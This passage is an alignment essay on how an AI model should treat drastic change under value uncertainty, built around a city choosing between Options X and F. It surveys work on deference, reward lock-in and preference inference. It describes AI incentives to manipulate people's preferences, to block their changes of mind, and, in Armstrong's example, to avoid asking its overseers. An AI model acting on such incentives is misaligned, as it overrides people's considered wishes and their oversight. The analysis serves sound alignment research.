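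Dearnaley and Gillen disagree less than they seem to. Dearnaley accepts that a capable agent will eventually treat people only as a source of data, and he thinks no rational agent could defer without limit. He expects the agent's confidence to be justified by then, which assumes, as Vendrov's reply does, that its beliefs are sound. Designers who don't want to rely on this assumption could build an agent whose deference doesn't depend on doubt. *The Veto Variable* mentions Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent with no preference between shorter and longer runs, which would accept shutdown even if it were certain of its objective.

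### When humility doesn't fade

*Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) describes a familiar defence of Bayesian reasoning, that growing evidence almost surely leads people with different priors to the truth. This result depends on conditions that may not hold for extreme outcomes. If they fail, an agent's doubt can last forever.

The evidence may not distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. In the earlier case, X has a 90% chance of being worth 30 and a 10% chance of being worth −250. If residents would give the plan the same ratings either way, each new rating is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the 10% never changes. X's expected value is still 2 after a million ratings, and the assistant keeps F. Human choices often fit several sets of values in this way.

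Scores can also share an error. None of the panels has ever lived under X, so they may all overlook the same thing. Suppose that 500 of the 900 units of noise variance come from a shared error and 400 from independent errors. Averaging reduces only the independent part:

X = [100/(100 + 500 + 400/n)] × 30

X is still worth 3 after one score, but only 4.3 after four, and never more than 5. The assistant therefore sticks with F however many scores it gets, unless someone finds a scoring method that doesn't share the error. An assistant that wrongly assumed the errors were independent would switch to X after four scores.

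Gillen gives the example of a builder who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. The builder will find and fix leaks and excess drag, but more lake tests won't show whether the ship can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Predicting that requires a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Gillen worries that AI developers have no such theory for the change from testing a system to relying on it.

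A different problem arises if none of the hypotheses being considered is true. Suppose volunteers try the simulations and report each day as good or bad. The assistant considers only two hypotheses, that one third of days are good and that two thirds are, but in fact half are. Each report doubles or halves the odds between the two hypotheses. After 100 reports, there is nearly an even chance that the odds favour one of them by more than 100 to 1, and later reports will eventually reverse this. If 60% of days were good instead, the assistant would become ever more certain of the wrong figure of two thirds.

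Augenblick and Rabin's result offers a partial test for this problem. If the assistant's confidence in one hypothesis moves from one half to two thirds and back five times, the squared changes add up to 0.28, which is already more than the 0.25 it should have expected over its whole future if its model was right. One such run could be chance, but designers who keep seeing them should suspect that the list of hypotheses is wrong. The test won't detect an assistant that settles on a false hypothesis with little back-and-forth.

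Designers can also make doubt last on purpose. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe a Bayesian agent whose actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior allows for rewards as low as −L. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. If L is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving −1,000 forever is enough to trigger the handover. The agent stays cautious about new things even after years of good rewards, because it has learned to expect rewards near the top of the range, so a new scheme could gain it little and lose it a great deal.

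Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own optimizing never brings about a given kind of event before a mentor has done so. The required L depends on the length of the shortest program that can recognize the event. However many favourable forecasts it received, such an agent wouldn't be the first to dissolve the city's households, but it also wouldn't be the first to produce a world without disease. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it can't distinguish good novelty from bad. It is impossible to compute exactly, so any real version would have to approximate it. The agent's utility function doesn't penalize unfamiliar outcomes, but forecasts alone would not make it give up its caution.

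### Doubt without caution

When an agent can't reduce its doubt any further, it averages over the remaining hypotheses and picks the option with the highest average. Whether this makes it cautious depends on how much each option is worth under those hypotheses. If the assistant can never rule out a 10% chance that X is worth −250, it refuses X forever. If it has the same amount of doubt but the 10% hypothesis makes X worth nothing, the average is 0.9 × 30 = 27, and the assistant adopts X.

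In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Scott Alexander (2022) illustrates lasting doubt with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It isn't sure which colour that is, so it uses its best guess. No amount of doubt about the colour would make it reconsider the paperclips, because they are good under every hypothesis it takes seriously.

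A commenter in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* observed that uncertainty about utility matters only while the agent can still learn about it. This is right in the sense that an agent with nothing left to learn behaves exactly as if the average of its hypotheses were its one fixed utility function, so its remaining doubt affects its choices the way a value would.

The two accounts can become close when a panel's scores share an error. After a very large number of scores that average 30, the humble assistant rates X at 5, and more scores with that average will never raise the rating. This is a deduction of 25 units, the same amount that the value account subtracts for unfamiliarity. But if a better plan's scores averaged 40, the assistant that values caution would rate the plan at 15 and choose it, while the humble assistant would rate it at 6.7 and keep F.

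## What happens after people endorse drastic change

The scores for Option X have so far come from people who studied the plan on paper. Suppose the residents try the simulations for a few months and come to approve of X. Neither account alone determines whether the humble assistant now goes ahead with X or whether the assistant built on the value account still resists. The humble assistant's response depends on how reliable the approval is, and the other assistant's response depends on whether it counts the values the residents used to hold or the ones they hold now.

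### Endorsement as evidence

A Bayesian assistant can treat approval as one more noisy score. Say that it is worth a score of 30 with a noise variance of 100. That is much less noise than the 900 for a panel's score, because the residents have now experienced some of what they are judging. To combine the scores, the assistant divides each by its variance:

X = (0/100 + 30/900 + 30/100) / (1/100 + 1/900 + 1/100) ≈ 15.8

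The first term in each bracket comes from the prior. X rises from 3 to 15.8 while F stays at 8, so the assistant adopts X. It would also adopt X after any approval with a noise variance below about 396, which corresponds to a typical error of about 20 units.

People's approval can be less steady than it looks. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated the same six pairs in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated pair changed about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. Some participants seemed to simplify how they decided as the study went on, while others varied more or less at random. An assistant can average out random variation by asking again, but that doesn't work for a real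 change of mind. Keswani and colleagues warn that choices alone are a poor guide to why people changed their answers.

The assistant also has to consider how it influenced the approval. If residents would approve a good plan 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, their approval raises the assistant's confidence that the plan is good from 50% to 80%. If the assistant runs a campaign that raises approval of bad plans to 60%, the same vote raises its confidence only to 57%. If the campaign would win approval for any plan, the vote provides no information, and X stays at 3.

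A humble assistant therefore expects to gain nothing from manufacturing approval, as long as it keeps track of what it did. If it mistakes the approval its campaign produced for independent endorsement, it can expect to raise X to 15.8 just by campaigning.

### Values fixed at the start

On the value account, the residents' approval may give the assistant no new information about what X delivers. It may mean only that they no longer mind the strangeness. In that case, the designers have to decide whose dislike D(X) measures.

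If they fix it on the day they switch the assistant on, the penalty stays at 25 and X stays at 5, however carefully the residents have thought about X. The assistant keeps F against their considered wishes. It also has a reason to stop them from changing their minds. If they would adopt X themselves once they approved of it, the outcome would be 3 units worse by the original values, so the assistant should be willing to sacrifice up to 3 units to prevent the change.

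Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this kind of effect "reward lock-in". They extend the standard mathematical model of an AI agent so that a person's preferences can change, including through the agent's actions. In one example, an AI chooses whether to show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. At first Bob never wants to see them, but if he became a believer he would always want to. If the designers record Bob's preferences while he is a believer, an AI that maximizes those preferences keeps showing him the theories. If he stopped believing them by chance, it would lead him to believe them again.

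Fixed values don't reliably prevent an AI from changing people, either. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition urges him to live as a poet, and he comes to hate that life. The AI keeps urging him on because it is still serving his original ambition.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, estimate how much an AI tied to people's past values could slow a whole society. In their simulations, people's values move towards whatever suits current conditions, while each person's AI assistant pulls them back towards its record of what they used to value. When conditions change at a steady rate, people fall behind by a fixed number of time steps:

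lag = (α + λ)/(λw)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its record, and w is how fast people learn from their conditions. With the default settings (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant has no pull. Raising α to 0.5 increases the lag to 120 steps. After a very large, sudden change in conditions, a population with weak assistants soon recovered, but one with strong assistants stayed stuck, and its members kept using their assistants, which still agreed with them.

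The model assumes that some set of values is best for current conditions and that people left alone will learn it, so an assistant that holds them back can only do harm. The simulations show how much an assistant could slow a change of values, but they can't show whether the change is an improvement, which the city would need to know about X.

### Values as they now are

The designers could instead have the assistant count whatever the residents value at the time. Once they are used to the simulations, the penalty on X falls from 25 to 2:

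U(X) = 30 − 2 = 28

The assistant now adopts X, so on this version the value account implies the same choice as the humility account. But the assistant also gains a motive to change the residents' minds. While they still dislike X, the best it can do for them is 8 units, from F. If it gets them to like X, it can deliver 28. Changing their minds is therefore worth up to 20 units to it, whether or not they want their minds changed.

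Bob's case works the same way. The first time the AI shows Bob a conspiracy theory, he objects and it loses 100 points. He then becomes a believer, and each further theory earns it 100 points. An AI that maximizes Bob's total satisfaction, as he feels it at the time, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases in which preferences can change once and never change back. Such an AI has an incentive to cause the change if people would be more satisfied on average afterward and it plans far enough ahead.

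A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. A recommender system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later. Judging everything by people's final preferences is worse, because it ignores their earlier objections. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery.

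*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) had already described the general problem that an agent that learns its values while acting on them may try to influence what it learns. In the paper's deliberately absurd example, an agent is evenly split between two hypotheses, that baking cakes is good and that killing people is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. Suppose it already expects them to answer "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake and earn 1 point by baking one. If it doesn't ask, it will stay evenly split and can expect 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points from causing three deaths, so it chooses not to ask. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have schemed to get the answer "cake".

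This agent breaks the martingale rule from the previous section, because it expects its beliefs to move in a particular direction if it asks. Armstrong requires agents' beliefs about values to follow that rule whatever action they take, and calls this "conservation of expected ethics". The rule also has to hold given any fact the agent might learn. Otherwise, an agent that expected to hear "the right option is whichever is harder" would avoid hearing it, even though hearing it wouldn't shift its average belief about cake or death.

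The requirement works if the residents' values are a fixed fact that the assistant is trying to discover. It doesn't help if the assistant's target is whatever the residents currently value, because a successful campaign really does change that. For agents whose values are meant to change, Armstrong proposes a different remedy, which pays the agent for what it loses in a change and charges it for what it gains. When the assistant switches from the residents' old values, u, to their new ones, v, its utility becomes

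v − (what it expects to achieve under v) + (what it would have achieved under u)

In the city, that is v − 28 + 8. If the residents change their minds and the assistant adopts X, it gets 28 − 28 + 8 = 8 units, the same as if they had never changed. So it has no reason to encourage or prevent the change. Afterwards it still prefers X, because the formula subtracts the same 20 units from the value of both plans.

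But an indifferent assistant can still do damage. Armstrong points out that it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present values. If it expected X to win a vote next week, it might still demolish the simulation centre now to make room for a bus stop. It also wouldn't avoid changing people's minds as a side effect of something else. Armstrong intends the indifference to cover only changes the designers have approved, and wants the agent to resist illegitimate ones, so somebody has to decide which changes are legitimate.

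### Values about how change comes about

Residents may care about both X and how they came to approve of it. Someone might be glad to change their mind after a month in the simulations, but horrified to learn that the assistant had won them over by hiding the drawbacks. This is a meta-preference, and an assistant that respects it would lower the penalty to 2 only if the residents accept how their minds were changed. X is then worth 28 after an honest trial and 5 after a deceptive campaign.

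The calculation is easy once somebody has decided which changes are acceptable, but that decision can't come from the mathematics. Carroll and colleagues show that other stories fit the same numbers as Bob's, and in some of them the influence looks desirable. For example, Bob could be a bored pupil who objects to his first mathematics lesson and later is eager for more.

They tried to avoid the question with a rule that an AI may influence people only if every version of those people that could result would prefer the AI's conduct to inaction. If inaction means keeping F, the rule forbids X, because the residents currently rate X at 5 and F at 8. It would allow X only if the initial penalty were 22 or less. In Bob's case, the rule allows only inaction. Carroll and colleagues compared this rule with seven other objectives and found that each of the eight either encourages undesirable influence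 or is too cautious to be practical.

They also assumed throughout that the AI knows everyone's preferences, including how those preferences would change. So the difficulty doesn't come from a lack of information, and an assistant can't resolve it by being humbler about its estimates.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that designers have to make this choice and propose stating it as a set of limits. At the end of the period, people should endorse what happened. The AI shouldn't shift their preferences too far or too fast, compared with some baseline, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. It should also avoid setting their immediate wants against their deeper commitments, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. One limit can rule out what another allows. For example, people could easily approve of X afterward because a campaign hid its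 drawbacks, but that campaign would violate the limit on factual accuracy.

How much influence is too much remains an open question, and the baseline is a problem here, as it was for the distance penalty. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have developed without the AI is a poor test when their existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. An AI that helped an addict stop wanting the drug, for example, would count as a strong influence.

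### Approval before and after

The residents could approve of X before or after living with it. The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on *transformative experience* explains why the difference matters. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it, and *personally* transformative if it changes what they care about. Having a child is a common example of both.

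If X would do no more than teach the residents something, the humility account fits their situation well. Their approval in advance is then weak evidence, because they don't yet know what they are judging. Like a second panel score, it raises the estimate of X only to 5.5, while approval afterwards raises it to 15.8.

If X would only change what the residents care about, their approval in advance matters more than their approval afterwards. The penalty represents the current residents' dislike of strangeness, and their advance approval shows that they are willing to accept it for the sake of the rest of what X brings. Afterwards they would have different values, so an assistant that counts the original values has no reason to defer to that later approval.

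A life in simulations would probably both teach a resident something and make them easier to delight. If they come out delighted, the assistant can't separate these effects from their approval alone. Tomašev and colleagues cite Paul to argue against tying people to their current values, since this could prevent the experiences through which values often change. But an experience can also change values for the worse, and people can't compare their old and new values from a neutral position.

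The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and expected future values. Suppose the assistant gives weight w to the residents' present values and the rest to the values they would have after living under X.

X = 5w + 28(1 − w) = 28 − 23w

Nobody's values change under F, so F is worth 8 whatever the weights are. X scores higher than F unless present values get at least 87% of the weight. This makes the disagreement precise, but the outcome depends on the weights. The approach also favours plans that make people easy to please, because the future residents would be very satisfied.

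### In vitro fertilization

In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, is a favourite example of the public accepting something it once found repugnant. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the British magazine *Nova* suggested in 1972 that test-tube babies were "the biggest threat since the atom bomb". Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* cites a 1969 Harris poll in which a majority of Americans thought producing such babies was "against God's will".

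Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Gallup polled Americans from 4 to 7 August. Kiefer reports in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* that 60% favoured the procedure, 28% opposed it, and 53% said they would use it themselves if they couldn't otherwise have a child.

The size of this reversal is uncertain. The Center for Genetics and Society accuses commentators of rewriting history to suggest that people will also get used to cloning and "designer babies". It points out that the public first reacted to the birth with fascination and approval. The two polls also used different questions. People can think a procedure is against God's will and still be glad that it gave a couple a child. Gallup's wording may have encouraged this, because it gave "not natural" as the reason to oppose IVF and helping childless couples as the reason to favour it.

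If many people did change their minds, the speed suggests that they learned something, because two weeks was too short for anyone to grow used to IVF and hardly any of those polled had experience of it. They had learned that IVF could produce a healthy baby, which some doctors had doubted. A single birth settles that question but provides little evidence about smaller risks. If 95% of babies are healthy under one hypothesis and 90% under another, one healthy baby raises an observer's confidence in the safer one from 50% to 51%.

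Objections to IVF combined factual doubts with moral values from the start. A literature review in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), prepared for the US government, ranked twelve ethical issues by how often writers had raised them. Risks to the child came first, the moral status of the embryo second, and the naturalness of the procedure ninth. The ranking covers only people who wrote about ethics, and the public may have had other priorities. In 1971, Britain's Medical Research Council had refused to fund the scientists behind IVF, both on ethical grounds and because nobody had yet tried the technique on other primates.

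Evidence could reduce the worry about harm to the child, and by 2003 more than a million babies had been born through IVF. In Australia, *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* found that support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. Growing evidence of safety and growing familiarity with IVF could explain that rise equally well.

The question about embryos is different, because healthy births can't show what an embryo is worth. Opinion on it is still divided. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024), a poll of American adults, found that 62% favoured protecting access to IVF. But a quarter wanted to ban the destruction of embryos created in the process, about a third opposed such a ban, and four in ten took neither side. An assistant that treated general approval of IVF as an answer to every objection would have ignored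 the objection to destroying embryos.

IVF is also an easier case than Option X. Most people who approved of it never had the treatment, so they judged it with values that the treatment hadn't changed. Under X, everyone who could report on the result would have lived through it.

### Mind uploading

Mind uploading, which nobody can yet do, would mean scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run the mind as software. In the destructive version, the scan destroys the brain. Some people think the person would wake up in the computer, while others think the person would die and a copy would take over.

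An upload's approval after the event can't settle whether the original person survived. The upload would remember being that person, and would probably report that everything had gone well in either case. If it would be pleased 95% of the time whether or not the original survived, an observer who thought survival was 50% likely should still think so after hearing its approval. In this respect, the upload's approval is like approval that the assistant has manufactured. It could still be good evidence about what life as an upload is like.

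So the decision depends heavily on what people think beforehand, and they may not trust their own judgement on it. Steiner suggests that if a future AI decided whether people should upload, how we felt about its decision might depend more on whether we trusted the AI's moral authority than on our own ability to answer the question.

Trusting an adviser can be reasonable. If an adviser recommends uploading 90% of the time when people would survive and 30% of the time when they wouldn't, its recommendation should raise someone's confidence in survival from 50% to 75%. But people need evidence for those percentages. They can check an adviser's record on medical treatments or bus routes, where the results eventually become clear. They have no such record for questions like whether people survive uploading, so they would have to assume that an adviser who is reliable about familiar things is also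 reliable about this. The humble assistant distrusts that kind of assumption in its own estimates of X.

On the value account, however, someone who wants to remain a biological human even if uploading would preserve their mind perfectly loses something by being uploaded, whatever an adviser argues. The upload may not mind the loss, especially if somebody has edited its preferences. An assistant that counted only current values could then easily produce a satisfied population by changing what people value.

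### Whether later approval deserves a discount

We have good reason to trust people's later approval of a drastic change less than they would like, because people adapt to what they have. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people, after making a choice, came to value the chosen option more and the rejected option less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Preferences about a way of life that nobody has tried are likely to be both weak and uncertain.

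Suppose adaptation adds 20 units to the score residents give X after a few months. Without that effect, their score would be 10, and X is worth only about 6.3 instead of 15.8, so the assistant keeps F. Any adaptation effect above about 16 units would have the same result.

The people who remain to approve may also be unrepresentative. If 1,000 residents try X, 400 hate it and leave, and 570 of the other 600 approve, a survey of current users would show 95% approval, although only 57% of those who tried X endorsed it. Even undemanding activities lose people. In the kidney study, 1,410 people took part, but only 404 gave valid answers in three or more sessions.

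Histories of technology can be selective in a similar way. Reason lists contraception, artificial insemination and IVF as practices people feared and then welcomed, and predicts that most people will come to accept human cloning too. A list of practices that people tried and continued to reject would support a different prediction. An assistant that learned only from the practices people came to accept would conclude that every refusal is temporary, and would have little reason to take the residents' first refusal of X seriously.

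But adaptation also affects people's opinion of the present. The residents have lived their whole lives under something like F, so they may like it partly out of habit. If the assistant takes 5 units off F's score for this reason, F falls from 8 to 4, and X again has the higher score at 6.3. An assistant that corrects only the later judgement for adaptation favours whatever came first.

If we never counted later approval in a change's favour, we would also have to reject most of what people now regard as moral progress. Under the US Comstock Act of 1873, courts could sentence people who distributed contraceptives to years of hard labour. In a much later Harris poll that Reason cites, 86% of Americans thought that having the birth control pill available was good for society. Much of that change was in people's values, so an assistant that had fixed its values in 1873 would still be trying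 to stop the sale of the pill.

This argument is partly circular, since people always call the changes that led to their own values progress. People whose society had changed for the worse might be just as pleased with it. But the values of people in 1873 were also the product of earlier changes, so the circularity gives no reason to prefer their judgement to a later one.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, follows this kind of distrust to its conclusion. According to some arguments about AI, even slightly wrong values would lead to a worthless future if a powerful agent optimized for them. Anyone who fully accepts this has reason to distrust every person whose values differ from theirs, including their own future self after reading a book or falling in love. They can trust only their present self. Carlsmith finds this conclusion unappealing and thinks the premises need more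 scrutiny.

A more defensible discount would depend on what caused the approval, not on how late it came. If the residents would have approved of X after a few months however bad it was, their approval should count for very little. If they could leave at any time and had accurate information about the alternatives, and the assistant hadn't tried to persuade them, it should count for much more. The assistant should also ask the 400 who left what they think.

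## Can human choices show which account is right?

To find out why residents avoid extreme outcomes, an assistant can study their choices and statements. But someone who thinks Option X will probably turn out badly can make the same choices as someone who expects it to work and dislikes how strange it is.

### Probability times value

Suppose X will either work as promised or go wrong, and two residents compare it with staying under Option F. Ann gives X only a 20% chance of working. Compared with F, she would gain 30 units if it worked and lose 10 if it didn't. Ben gives X an 80% chance of working but dislikes the strangeness, which would take 22.5 units off his gain and add 30 to his loss, so he would gain 7.5 if it worked and lose 40 if it didn't.

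Ann: 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10 = 6 − 8 = −2

Ben: 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.2 × 40 = 6 − 8 = −2

Both refuse. If the city could halve the damage from a failure, both totals would rise to 2 and both would accept. Their choices depend only on the products of probability and value, 6 and −8, which are the same for Ann and Ben.

New evidence doesn't separate them either. Suppose a pilot project has a result that is four times as likely if X works as if it doesn't. Ann's confidence rises from 20% to 50% and Ben's from 80% to 94%, so X is now worth 10 to her and about 4.7 to him, and both accept. Ben responds as Ann does because his dislike is weaker than the 25-unit penalty in the running example, which kept X below F whatever the evidence.

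Economists call values like Ben's *state-dependent* because the same thing is worth different amounts in different states of the world. Leonard Savage's theory of subjective probability avoids the problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. If money were worth the same in every state, the assistant could offer a ticket that pays $100 if X works. Ann would pay up to $20 for it and Ben up to $80.

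The economist Robert Aumann challenged this assumption in a 1971 letter to Savage. A man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation may have no use for money if she dies, so his bets on her survival don't reveal how likely he thinks it is. Bets on extreme outcomes have the same problem. Nobody works under X, and the simulations supply whatever people want, so $100 might be worth nothing if the ticket pays.

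### Preferences or errors of reasoning

Ann and Ben both reason perfectly, but real residents don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much harder imperfect reasoning makes the problem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's good sense and biases. An observer knows what the person would do in every situation and has to work out p and R from that.

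Any reward function fits the behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. An agent that picks one of these reward functions and maximizes it can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

When many explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and succeeds. A third is that they want the opposite at every moment, and always fail. A program can produce each of these from a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. Reversing both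 parts of the correct explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way, gives another that is about as simple as the original.

The correct explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify every bias in detail. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the correct explanation is likely to be longer but don't prove it, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

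They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's desires or reasoning that can't be derived from observation. People rely on such assumptions whenever they judge that a friend is being irrational, and they often agree on these judgments.

Few designers would be tempted by the absurd explanations, but ruling them out doesn't help the assistant much, because the value account and the humility account are both sensible. Asking the residents also requires assumptions, since their answers are behaviour too. The assistant has to assume that the residents are honest and know their own minds, which is easier to believe when they are asked about bus routes than when they are asked about X.

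### Choices between unfinished stories

One way forward is to assume more about how people choose. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, do this for a common way of training AI systems, in which people watch two short clips of behaviour and pick the better one. (Both also worked on the example of Alice and her vegetables.)

In their illustration, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step costs one point. Clip A shows one step to the left and clip B shows two steps. The usual model of people's choices adds up the rewards within each clip, so it predicts that everyone will prefer A, which scores −1, to B, which scores −2. But a sensible person also considers what happens after the clip ends. If moving left leads to a dead end, B may be better. If the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, A is better.

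Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

score = rewards during the clip + V(final state)

V is the person's own estimate of future reward from the final state, and it may be wrong. Suppose someone expects six more steps after clip A and two after clip B. Clip A scores −1 − 6 = −7 and clip B scores −2 − 2 = −4, so they pick B. Someone who wants the treasure just as much but thinks the grid wraps around might expect only one more step after A, which raises its score to −2, so they pick A.

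An earlier alternative, *cumulative advantage*, scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one, and relies on the person knowing how the environment works. If the person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, an agent with an accurate model of the grid will conclude that the person likes the left edge for its own sake.

The bootstrapped model depends on two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences between complete futures, including gambles between them. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the complete future they imagine following it. Their picture of the future can be mistaken, but it must be the same for every clip, and in it the starting point must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

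Marklund and Van Roy prove an *alignment theorem* from these axioms. Some pair of functions r and V explains all the person's choices between clips, and in every such pair, r ranks complete futures as the person does. The person's beliefs affect V, but they affect r only by adding the same constant to every reward, which changes no preferences. For example, if two clips end in the same state, V is the same for both, so any preference between them must come from the rewards.

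The researchers tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One of them believed it could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The method recovered their shared reward function from about 15,000 choices by either person, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned more slowly when estimates of the future influenced choices more, and faster when all clips ended in the same state. The simulated people followed the model exactly, so the experiment shows that the method works if the model is right, but not that real people choose this way.

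For the city, the assistant could show residents stories about life in the simulations. In the table, each resident gets 1 unit from a month at home and estimates that being at home afterwards is worth zero. Ann enjoys the simulations but fears what they will lead to, while Ben dislikes them and expects to keep disliking them.

| Story | Score for Ann | Score for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A month at home | 1 | 1 |
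| A month in the simulations, then home again | 3 | −2 |
| A month in the simulations, with no return yet | 3 − 20 = −17 | −2 − 15 = −17 |

Neither Ann nor Ben would choose the third story over the first. Only Ann would choose the second over the first, which shows that she objects to what comes later. An agent using the usual model would mistake her fear of the future for a dislike of the simulations themselves, which is Ben's objection.

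This works for a visit, but X is meant to be permanent. A story in which the city dissolves its households can't end with those households intact, so the assistant can't give it the same ending as a story about F. Permanent change also breaks the second axiom, because where the residents start then permanently affects how they live. The constant that beliefs add to the rewards could then differ between X and F, and the theorem no longer guarantees that r contains only what people want.

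A more basic limit is that the method corrects for mistaken beliefs about what will happen, but not for mistaken judgements of how good it would be. Suppose Ben thinks he wouldn't love the simulations, but he would. That mistake goes into r, and the assistant treats it as part of what he values. Marklund and Van Roy assume that people can judge from a clip, at least to some extent, whether they are getting what they want, but they note that people often can't see everything relevant. For example, a clip of life under X might show only residents lying in chairs.

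If the change is reversible, the method could therefore distinguish a dislike of extreme outcomes from false predictions about where they lead, but not from unreliable judgements of their worth, which the humility account is mainly about.

### The reversal tests

Philosophers have tried to test whether a dislike of change is a mistake by asking people about the opposite change. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, use the example of a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence, which many people think would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether lowering intelligence would be good instead. Most say no, which implies that present intelligence is better than anything slightly higher or lower. That would be a lucky coincidence, so people who believe it should explain why it is true. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

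Bostrom and Ord accept that some explanations can succeed:

- Evolution may have already found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body.
- The transition may cost more than the improvement is worth. The United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better.
- The possible losses may be larger than the possible gains.
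- Some people think we owe benefits only to those who exist now or will exist whatever we do. A very radical change might replace them with different people.

They argue that none of these justifies opposition to greater intelligence, and support this with a *double reversal test*. In the test, a chemical in the water supply will cause mild brain damage, and a permanent gene therapy would raise intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and everyone will slowly become more intelligent than people were before the contamination. Almost nobody would want the city to put poison in the water to prevent this. But leaving the water alone has the same result as enhancing people who were never poisoned, so anyone who would leave it alone has a strong reason to think that enhancement would have been good.

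The test is quite effective against people who oppose a deliberate change but would happily let the same change happen by itself, but it doesn't distinguish between the two accounts. A resident who values familiarity loses something if life moves far from what they know in either direction, and a resident who distrusts forecasts should distrust them in either direction. Both could also consistently object if the city were drifting towards X on its own. Extreme outcomes are by definition very large changes, and Bostrom and Ord add that the simple test is less decisive for such changes because it is less surprising for the best value to lie somewhere within a wide range.

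Attachment can also survive the test. In one experiment that Bostrom and Ord discuss, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had, although roughly half should have preferred the other gift. Bostrom and Ord concede that the students may have become attached to their gifts, which needn't be irrational. They still think someone judging a policy should count such feelings among its consequences instead of just expressing them, as an assistant built on the value account would.

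Cohen and Nebel defend a bias towards existing valuable things, which gives an even more direct answer. If a resident opposes replacing the old library with either a bigger or a smaller one, that is because both plans would destroy it, so no coincidence is involved. But few people seem to be attached in this way to their present level of intelligence. If they were, adding poison to the water wouldn't sound so absurd.

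Bostrom and Ord also cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, where attachment seems a less likely explanation. Some customers had a much more reliable supply than others, and the researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of price and reliability.

| Customers | Chose their own current service | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| High reliability | 60.2% | 5.7% |
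| Low reliability | 58.3% | 5.8% |

Customers are unlikely to have been attached to their power cuts. They knew from experience what their own service was like and had to guess about the other one, so doubt could have produced much of this pattern. Experience and attachment are both harder to use as explanations for an experiment on imaginary investments, in which an option became much more popular when the researchers described it as the one already in an inherited portfolio.

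### How much of a good thing people want

Bostrom and Ord criticize the US President's Council on Bioethics for expressing doubts about much longer lives while not wanting shorter ones. Many people seem to share this view. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked participants to choose their ideal amounts of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100, and their ideal IQ and lifespan with no upper limit. The first study had 2,392 participants in nine countries and regions, and the second had 5,650 in 27, all members of the public recruited online.

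Average ideals for the five scales were mostly between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of participants wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted complete happiness. The average ideal IQ was about 123. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years. When the researchers added a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median rose to 120 years, and only 29.3% of participants wanted to live forever.

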